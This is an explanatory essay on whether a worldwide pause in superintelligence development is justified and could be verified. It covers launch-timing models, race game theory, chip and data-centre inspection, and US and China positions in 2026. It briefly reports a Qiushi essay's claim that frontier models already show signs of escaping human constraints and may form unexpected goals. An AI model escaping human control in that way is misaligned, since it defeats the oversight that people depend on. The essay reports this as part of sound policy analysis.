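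The effect is much larger if safety research keeps making steady progress. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) calculated when to launch to give humanity the best chance of surviving. If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1%, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes about 29 years from a starting risk of 20%. With the same starting risk and the same safety progress, the best delay is eight months, 11 years or 29 years, depending on which death rate you use and whether future people count.

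Binder's model also suggests that governments may launch AI too early. A government that cared only about its own survival, and saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed by its enemies, would accept an AI risk of about 9%. A new safety technique could backfire by making AI just safe enough for such a government to launch, when humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified for the sake of future people. Replying to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he doesn't think only existing people matter, but that it is worth working out what follows from that assumption. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this evasive, because policymakers may take the result as advice. He also objects that the model leaves out what people want. He suspects most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse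 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Consent is a good reason not to turn Bostrom's numbers directly into policy. But a halt also imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, especially those too old or ill to wait long. It is also unclear how much most people care about the distant future. One commenter on Bostrom's paper cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The usual moral case for delay is that preventing the loss of all future generations far outweighs any harm to people now alive. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* argues that this case seems to need assumptions beyond utilitarianism.

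What people lose by waiting could also change during a halt. Keep The Future Human, which proposes building AI tools but not general-purpose systems that rival people, argues that these tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. Carlsmith expects that people would give up more than this implies. But if medicine cut deaths from ageing by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. Existing AI could also make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people design biological weapons. If it raised the background risk to 1% a year, someone who cared mainly about future generations would stop waiting after four years instead of seven in the example.

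A short local halt does little harm through delay. A company with a three-month lead can delay superintelligence by at most about three months, and at Carlsmith's death rate just under 0.2% of people now alive would die in that time. The halt is therefore justified if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. A worldwide halt of 30 years is much harder to justify for the same people. At least a fifth of them would die during it, so they could benefit only if launching now carried a risk above 20%. MIRI thinks the risk is far higher. But if the risk is 10%, which Scher and colleagues consider reason enough to stop, a 30-year halt makes sense only if you also count people who have not been born.

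## Whether rivals would rather stop if others stopped

Someone can believe that a worldwide halt would make everyone safer and still think it hopeless, because they expect each country to want to continue no matter what the others do. Others expect that most countries would gladly stop if they were sure their rivals had. How much force a halt would need depends largely on who is right.

### Two games

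According to *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, the pessimistic view treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment developed at RAND in the 1950s. In the usual version, the police question two partners in crime separately and offer each a lighter sentence for betraying the other. Each does better by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

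In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter should hunt whichever animal they expect the other to hunt. Both hunting the stag and both hunting rabbits are stable outcomes, because neither hunter gains by switching alone.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, nobody wants to cheat as long as they trust the others, so the main job is to create that trust, partly through inspections. If the race were a prisoner's dilemma, every party to a halt would want to cheat, and only a lasting threat of punishment would stop them. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and that a treaty would probably need little enforcement, whereas MIRI's plan includes bombing data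 centres as a last resort.

### A worked example

Carlsmith gives a simple example with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise it shapes the world that follows. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival shapes the world. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is 10%, and otherwise the two share influence in some way.

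Carlsmith doesn't say how much each world in which humanity survives is worth, so the values here are invented. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world your country leads is worth 1, a world the rival leads is worth 0.2, and a shared world is worth 0.8. The rival's values are the same with the countries swapped. If both countries rush, each finishes first half the time.

- If both hold back, you get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
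- If you rush alone, you get 0.5 × 1 = 0.50.
- If you hold back while the rival rushes, you get 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.
- If both rush, you get the average of the last two, 0.29.

| Your payoff | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.29 |

This is a stag hunt, in which each country does better by matching its rival. If the rival holds back, a country gets 0.72 by holding back and 0.50 by rushing. If the rival rushes, it gets 0.29 by rushing and 0.08 by holding back. Both countries would rather hold back together than rush together, but either outcome can last.

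Now let *p* be the chance you give to the rival holding back. Holding back is the better choice when

0.72*p* + 0.08(1 − *p*) > 0.50*p* + 0.29(1 − *p*)

which means *p* has to be above 0.21/0.43, or about 49%. Two countries that each put the other's chance of holding back at 40% will both rush, though neither wants that outcome. This is why Carlsmith warns that assuming your opponent will defect can make it true.

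The trust required can be much higher. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the United States counts Chinese dominance as no better than extinction and cares only about avoiding these disasters, it will build, since that is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China wouldn't build one.

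The kind of game can also change while the danger stays the same. If the value of a shared world falls from 0.8 to 0.5, holding back together is worth only 0.45. Rushing alone is still worth 0.50, so each country now wants to rush whatever the other does. Both would still prefer 0.45 to the 0.29 they get when both rush, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. This happens once the value of a shared world drops below about 0.56. Two governments can therefore agree about the risk of extinction and still need a treaty with real penalties, because they dislike sharing power.

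The result also depends on how much a halt reduces the risk. If the shared world is again worth 0.8 but a halt reduces the risk only to 40%, holding back together is worth 0.48, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. So anyone who expects alignment research to stall during a halt should also expect more cheating.

### How high the risk has to be

The argument draws heavily on *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which compares three games. In the arms race, a player loses one unit by building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In the "suicide race", if either player builds, everything is destroyed and both lose ten units. In the third game, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, so the payoffs are halfway between those of the other two.

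| Your payoff | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the suicide race, neither side has a reason to build AI, even if the other does. Grace compares this to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because almost nobody wants to do it. With her numbers, the third game is a stag hunt for any chance of doom between 45% and 90%.

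Those limits depend on the payoffs she chose. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives a more general rule. Let *W* be the gain from winning safely, *D* the loss from doom and *q* the chance that the winner loses control, and let a world where nobody builds be worth 0. Building alone is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is negative, so that a player would rather stop if the other has stopped, when

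*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the risk of doom has to be above 50% for a player to prefer that everyone stop. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect how much a player needs to trust the others before stopping.

The post responds to people such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that any arms control in a tight race to superintelligence would be "extremely unstable". The disagreement is partly about *W*. Aschenbrenner thinks the winner might gain a permanent military and economic advantage. A commenter on the post added that leaders might also hope superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. Either prospect would make people accept a higher risk.

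RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is more favorable to cooperation than its title suggests. It finds that countries tend to race when the advantage of being first is greater than the risks they perceive. When the risks seem greater, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. The basic model assumes that exactly one country will build the technology and lets each country choose only how fast to go, so it is better evidence about slowing down than about halting.

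### The Leuven model

The most detailed version of the argument for a moratorium is *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by seven authors at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions. It describes two states that each decide once whether to race or pause. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a winner that paused has no such risk. A state that pauses can still win later, so the pause is a temporary halt for safety rather than a permanent ban.

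The model has four parameters:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, measures how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The more of it there is, the less a given advantage in capability decides who wins.

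Four outcomes are possible. In "Preemption" both states race, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause. "Trust" is the stag hunt, where each state will pause if it expects the other to. In "Subversion" the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake the leader.

Putting numbers into the preprint's formulas shows how bad a catastrophe has to seem when the two states are level:

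| Conditions | Both race | Each pauses if the other does | Both pause regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes both states more willing to pause. When the gap between them is large, the leader will pause at a lower *C* than the laggard. Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader will then pause once *C* is above about 1.4, even if the laggard races, but the laggard won't pause until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which is the Subversion outcome.

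A column in The New Indian Express applied the model to Amodei's plan and placed it in Subversion, because Amodei expects the laggard to keep going and wants to hold it back with export controls. The formulas support the column's criticism that taking away chips won't persuade the laggard to stop, since a wider gap raises the *C* it needs. But a wider gap also makes the laggard less likely to win if it races, so export controls could still reduce the danger. The column also noted that American officials talk as if the winner takes everything. President Trump has said "Whoever wins AI, wins". An agreement becomes harder to reach the more leaders believe this.

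Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume, because fear of losing control is growing. They point to the 2023 open letter, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern among researchers and the public, and some among officials, but the leaders who decide must themselves consider *C* high. In September 2026, according to the same column, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax".

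### Companies play for different stakes

A company that thinks only about profit is harder to deter than a government, because losing control of AI could wipe out a government's whole population but can take no more from the company than its future profits. Even such companies might hold back, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In the paper's model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle.

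Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI progress. What the companies do depends on the hazard, the rate at which racing leads to disaster:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- If it is between that and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and restraint are stable.
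- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is stable and constant racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a company then gains less by racing instead of keeping pace with safety research. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, as well as making the systems safer. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices.

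In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each company suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, they always race until disaster. When it is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and when it is high, they are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, faster monitoring can at first make an early stop less stable, because each company is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. Monitoring has to become faster still before stopping is stable again.

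Companies and governments may therefore be in different games. If American companies face a prisoner's dilemma while the American and Chinese governments face a stag hunt, each government could force its own companies to stop, and the two would mainly need to trust each other. But Roussel and colleagues point out that politicians also compete at home. A president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about a danger that might be ten years away.

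### Many rivals, and rivals who see no danger

Two-player models make a halt look easier than it is. Suppose you have five rivals, and any one of them rushing would do as much harm as the rival in Carlsmith's example. You would need to be 49% sure that all five will hold back. If their decisions are independent, each must be about 87% likely to hold back. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone.

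Some players may also think the danger is imaginary. For them, every risk of extinction in the worked example is zero, and rushing is better whatever the other side does. Such a player who values a shared world at 0.8 would still prefer a joint halt (0.8) to a joint rush (0.6), so it might sign a treaty with strong enforcement. One who values a shared world at only 0.5 would rather everyone rushed, and would gain nothing from a treaty. Game theorists call this a deadlock. One player of either kind is enough to make a worried rival rush as well.

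A deadlock can disappear if players come to believe in the risk. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the unsafe option earn 68 each if there is no chance of disaster, and two who always choose the safe option earn 59 each. The safe pair does better once the risk of losing everything passes about 13%. But players are still tempted to choose the unsafe option in each round, so the game is then closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt.

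This weakens Katzke and Futerman's case for light enforcement. Trust might be enough between two governments that both fear losing control of AI, but they would still need a way to stop a third government that doesn't share that fear.

### What would show which game it is

Public statements are weak evidence of whether developers would rather stop if their rivals stopped. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so". A developer could give this answer in a stag hunt, where each player would rather stop if the others did, or in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather continue. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a joint halt to everyone continuing, and they have even more reason to encourage their rivals to stop.

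A more informative test would be how a company or country acts when it has good evidence that its rivals have stopped. In a stag hunt it stops too, and in a prisoner's dilemma it speeds up or looks for a way to cheat. The partial pauses of summer 2026 are a poor test, because no company saw its rivals stop completely.

The terms a government asks for would also help show whether it would rather stop if its rivals did. A government that mainly wants to know what its rival is doing probably doubts that it can trust that rival. If it also wants loopholes for itself, it probably intends to use them. If it turns down even a halt that it could fully verify, it may be in a deadlock, meaning it would rather continue even if its rival stopped.

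There is some evidence that China isn't committed to racing. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, it doesn't talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also don't see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States hasn't raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025, however, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

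A country that isn't racing could start if it decided that its rival was. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could push China into one. Grace draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same logic: if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

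## Whether the United States and China could agree and check each other

A government willing to stop if its rival does needs to know whether the rival has stopped. In the stag hunt example, each country had to be about 49% sure that the other would stop. Promises alone are unlikely to give Washington and Beijing that much confidence, so a lot depends on what each could check for itself.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement if both seriously wanted one but either might use the full resources of a state to cheat. They concluded that checking is probably feasible, even at short notice, though most technical methods need years of development. Until those are ready, inspectors would have to rely on physical access to data centres.

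| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Chips that go missing on the way to a declared site | Chips sold before tracking began, or made in a hidden factory | Counting and cameras, yes; chips that report their own location need better security |
| Declaring and inspecting sites | Missing or extra chips at known sites | Sites that nobody declared | Yes, if governments let inspectors in |
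| Checking what chips do | Banned training at known sites | Small runs, and research done by existing models | Mostly no |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret research and false records | Small teams that are loyal or frightened | Yes |
| Intelligence | Undeclared sites and suspicious purchases | Work that leaves few visible traces | Yes, but nobody knows how much it misses |

### Following the chips

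Chips are the easiest part of AI to track, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and very few companies can make the best ones. Carlsmith points to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that uses those machines.

Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory, count it again at the data centre, and install cameras to check that it stays there. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies look for them through sales records, electricity use and surprise inspections. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

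A chip could also report its own location. Servers around the world would send it messages, and it would reply with a digital signature made with a secret key unique to that chip. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away. A rival would learn roughly where the chip is without entering the building. The weak point is that anyone who extracts the key can copy it into another device, leave that device at the declared site, and use the chip somewhere else.

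American export controls both help and hinder the tracking of chips. They keep the best chips in fewer countries, which leaves fewer governments to persuade. But they give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which foreign inspectors could see only with China's permission. Trump said in November 2026 that if the United States doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported.

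### Looking inside data centres

Each country would declare its data centres, and inspectors would compare the chips inside with the declaration. They would have to decide how small a site they could safely ignore. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. A banned run would take two years on the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored, but just over two days on 5,000.

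Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what they are being used for. The same chips can answer users' questions, which the draft treaty allows, or train a large model, which it doesn't. One solution is for the data centre's operator to record every job and for inspectors to confirm as many as they can. The operator then has to show that the unexplained computing time is too short for a banned training run. Inspectors might confirm a job by rerunning part of it in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak information, but they would have to build one first.

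The accounts would have to be nearly complete. By the draft treaty's figures, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes 32 chip-years (16 H100s for two years). A data centre with 10,000 H100s could do that with about 0.3% of its annual capacity. A looser limit would be easier to verify. If the treaty banned only runs above 10²⁶ operations, a banned run would take at least 32% of the data centre's annual capacity, which is much harder to hide.

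Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are only text. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve users but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart find this especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and nobody has to see the operator's code. But one group of 128 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in three months, so MIRI's treaty would need smaller groups or further checks.

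Special hardware may eventually do better. One design attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor saves samples of the chip's memory so that inspectors can compare them with the job the operator declared, and its case destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Measuring a chip's electricity use is simpler, but a government trying to cheat could probably disguise training as something else.

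These checks were designed mainly for pretraining. Reinforcement learning and automated research both involve running a model for long periods, which can look like serving customers. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to know what people are asking the models to do, which is far more sensitive than the number of chips in a building.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and other international agreements provide strong precedents for both. A researcher might tell an inspector that the official records are false, or that several colleagues have left for a project nobody will discuss. These methods matter most for the draft treaty's limits on research, because people can work on algorithms in an ordinary office. But a government can keep a secret project small, staff it with loyal people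 and threaten anyone who talks.

Each country would also keep spying on the other, which the draft treaty supports so that neither has to depend on shared inspectors. Satellites can spot new buildings and power lines, and purchase records can lead to an undeclared site. Spying doesn't need the other side's permission. Its main weakness is that a country that finds no violations can't be sure there are none.

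### Missiles and germs

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Each could count the other's silos by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, each country also stationed inspectors outside the gates of a missile plant in the other. Recording AI chips as they leave the factory would be similar, although there are millions of them and each is far easier to hide than a missile.

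The Biological Weapons Convention, which the two countries also signed in 1972, had no inspections. The Soviet Union then built an enormous secret germ weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that supposedly made drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a breach, but Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted the breach in 1992.

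Inspections might have exposed the programme sooner. Still, the case shows that a government can hide much of a forbidden programme for well over a decade if it looks like ordinary science, as research on algorithms does. AI is easier to police than germ weapons in one way, because training a frontier model still takes a huge number of scarce chips. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported one expert's view that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

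### How quickly a cheat could catch up

Better algorithms are the hardest gap to close, because they let a secret project achieve more with the same chips. Suppose everyone stops except one project, which has a fraction *f* of the leader's compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, the project reaches the frozen frontier after

*T* = *h* × log₂(1/*f*) months.

Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the halving time, *h*, is about eight months. A project with 10% of the leader's compute needs 3.3 halvings to catch up, which would take about 2.2 years. The estimate's 95% range is 5 to 14 months, which would put the catch-up time between 1.4 and 3.9 years. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated a faster rate, with algorithms becoming about six times as efficient every year.

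| How fast algorithms improve | Catch-up time with 10% of the compute | With 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Half the 2024 estimate (compute needed halves every 16 months) | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |
| The 2024 estimate (every 8 months) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| The 2025 estimate (sixfold a year) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Double the 2024 estimate (every 4 months) | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

A halt could slow the rate of progress, as Carlsmith expects. Past progress came from many well-equipped laboratories that could build on each other's ideas. A secret project would work largely alone, especially if the treaty also stopped others from publishing.

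Automated research could have the opposite effect. In lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, predicted much faster progress within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). A secret project could also use existing models to automate research, but running them would leave fewer of its few chips for experiments.

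Nobody knows how much compute a government could hide. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A project with 7% of the leader's compute would catch up in 2.6 years at the 2024 rate or 1.5 years at the faster one. This is only a rough guide, because it compares two sites rather than two countries, and because a site as large as Horinger would be hard to keep secret.

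Checks have to expose a secret project before it catches up, but they don't have to be perfect. If whistleblowers and intelligence together have a 50% chance of finding a secret project each year, then at the 2024 rate of algorithmic progress, a project with 10% of the leader's compute has a 22% chance of catching up unnoticed, and one with 1% has a 5% chance. If algorithms become six times as efficient every year, those chances rise to 41% and 17%. Tracking chips is therefore valuable even though it can't stop research, because it limits a secret project's compute.

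A secret project that breaks the halt and catches up has only reached the level where everyone else stopped. If the halt begins well before AI becomes dangerous, there is more time to find the project.

Even so, Carlsmith expects controls on compute to work for at least a few years, provided that the limits tighten as algorithms improve. At the sixfold rate, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 5 × 10²¹ after three years to prevent the same abilities. Carlsmith is much less confident about a halt of several decades. The United States might be able to verify that China wasn't building new data centres, but it would be far harder to check that no state-backed team was improving algorithms on chips that had escaped the inspectors.

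If one side expelled the inspectors, the other's only remaining options might be cyberattacks or air strikes. Carlsmith suggests countries could prepare for this by building approved data centres where the other side could easily destroy them. This might make cheating less tempting, but it would also make an attack easier for a government that had misread the evidence.

### Approving the next model together

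Verification gets harder again when a country wants to resume. It would have to convince its rival that its next model was safe, and Carlsmith warns that the inspectors might leak its training methods. Such a leak would shorten the halt by helping secret projects. At the 2024 rate, a method that halves the compute needed for a given ability saves a cheat eight months. Carlsmith adds that the leading country would give up its lead in algorithms, which a simple freeze would preserve, and would not regain it if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would end the United States' technological lead and might expose sensitive information, but they consider this less dangerous than a race.

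Safety research is easier to share than the full recipe for a model. Countries could also agree on a set of tests and run them inside a sealed part of a chip, so that both sides could see the results without seeing each other's secrets. Nvidia's chips already have a version of this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt it is secure enough against a determined government. The tests also can't yet establish many of the things an approval would depend on.

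Another idea is to have an AI system examine the secret material and report only its verdict. Both countries would have to trust that system, but much of the purpose of a halt would be to allow time to develop AI that trustworthy.

### Washington's position

President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to keep the American lead over China, but he has not ruled out all regulation. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, Trump accepted that the government could "put guardrails" on AI but accused unnamed "negative forces" of raising dangers that he said wouldn't happen, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

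David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said that a company frightened by its own models should slow down without asking anyone's permission. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that Sacks also suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. That motive may explain some of the companies' enthusiasm for regulation, but a company that followed Sacks' advice could slow down only until its rivals caught up.

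During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, Trump said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that he didn't want to open up American AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at four to eight months. If Trump doesn't want to open up American AI to China, he is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

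On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). Its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments give China nothing to inspect, although people who learn to audit a frontier company could be useful under a later treaty.

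### Beijing's position

Chinese officials and state media talk about the danger fairly openly. In a February 2026 China Daily interview, *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry*, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first, though the newspaper noted that his views were not necessarily its own. In September the state-run Global Times reported warnings from Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, *2026*, 2026).

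A month later, the Chinese news site The Paper interviewed Nicolas Miailhe, who helps run the nonprofit AI Safety Connect, at a forum in Xiong'an. The interview appears in 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (roughly, "Miailhe: if AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"). Miailhe said that slowing down would require the United States and China to agree on what not to do and both comply, since otherwise other countries would have little reason to hold back. He also praised a safety framework that China had published in September, which lists loss of control among the risks. Coverage like this suggests that Beijing tolerates talk of slowing down, but it doesn't show that Xi wants to slow down.

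Better evidence of official thinking appeared on 16 November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), by 青原 (2026), says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people didn't expect and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

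Most of the essay concerns other problems, including poor countries' lack of access to AI, and it does not call for a slowdown. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Its author accuses "individual countries" of using export controls and exclusive clubs to split the industry, and says the resulting distrust has held up work on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust from there. This approach is sensible if there are decades to spare, but much too slow if a treaty has to be in force within two years.

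### What they have agreed

At the September summit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

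A hotline could be valuable after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. Without one, Beijing might mistake a break-in by hundreds of American AI agents for a deliberate attack. But a hotline depends on each country reporting its own accidents, and it doesn't let either side see what the other is training.

Days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had nevertheless agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as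 saying the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

At that week's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's appeal. But back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said superintelligence "may be too super" and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He didn't explain what these would be, when they would start or how they would apply to the two countries.

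This is a change from September, when Trump was reluctant to add any guardrails. But none of the steps announced so far requires either country to limit its training runs or admit the other's inspectors. Even the slow route Scher and colleagues propose begins with the two governments telling each other about their data centres and most powerful systems. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where such an exchange would be a modest request.

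## What AI developers have said, 2023 to 2026

Any halt that governments agreed on would mostly bind a few companies. Their leaders have talked about slowing AI since 2023, but hardly any have called for a halt. Most want the option to slow down later, or want to slow down now without stopping, and news reports have often described either position as a call for a pause.

### Agreeing on the danger, 2023 and 2024

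In February 2023 Altman wrote that the most advanced AI projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increase the compute used to create new models. A month later the Future of Life Institute quoted him in its letter and added that this point had arrived. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis didn't sign the letter.

Hassabis later explained why. He said a six-month halt would have stopped only the people who signed, and nobody would have monitored it, so the whole world would have to take part, including China. He also thought a long halt could do harm, because after ten years of better chips someone in a garage might have the computing power of a data centre, and the race would no longer be between a few companies whose leaders know each other. This overhang objection also applies to a worldwide halt.

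At the end of May 2023, all three men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 people signed, and Meta was the one major developer missing. The statement didn't ask for a halt, a slowdown or a law. Hassabis signed because he wanted credible people to contradict the idea that there was no risk. The signatures are good evidence of what these executives believed about the danger, but they had declined to pause two months earlier, and the statement didn't commit them to reconsider.

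Altman and two other OpenAI leaders went further that same month, suggesting that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grow each year, and that the world would probably need an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They thought stopping superintelligence altogether would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. OpenAI's position in 2026 is quite close to this.

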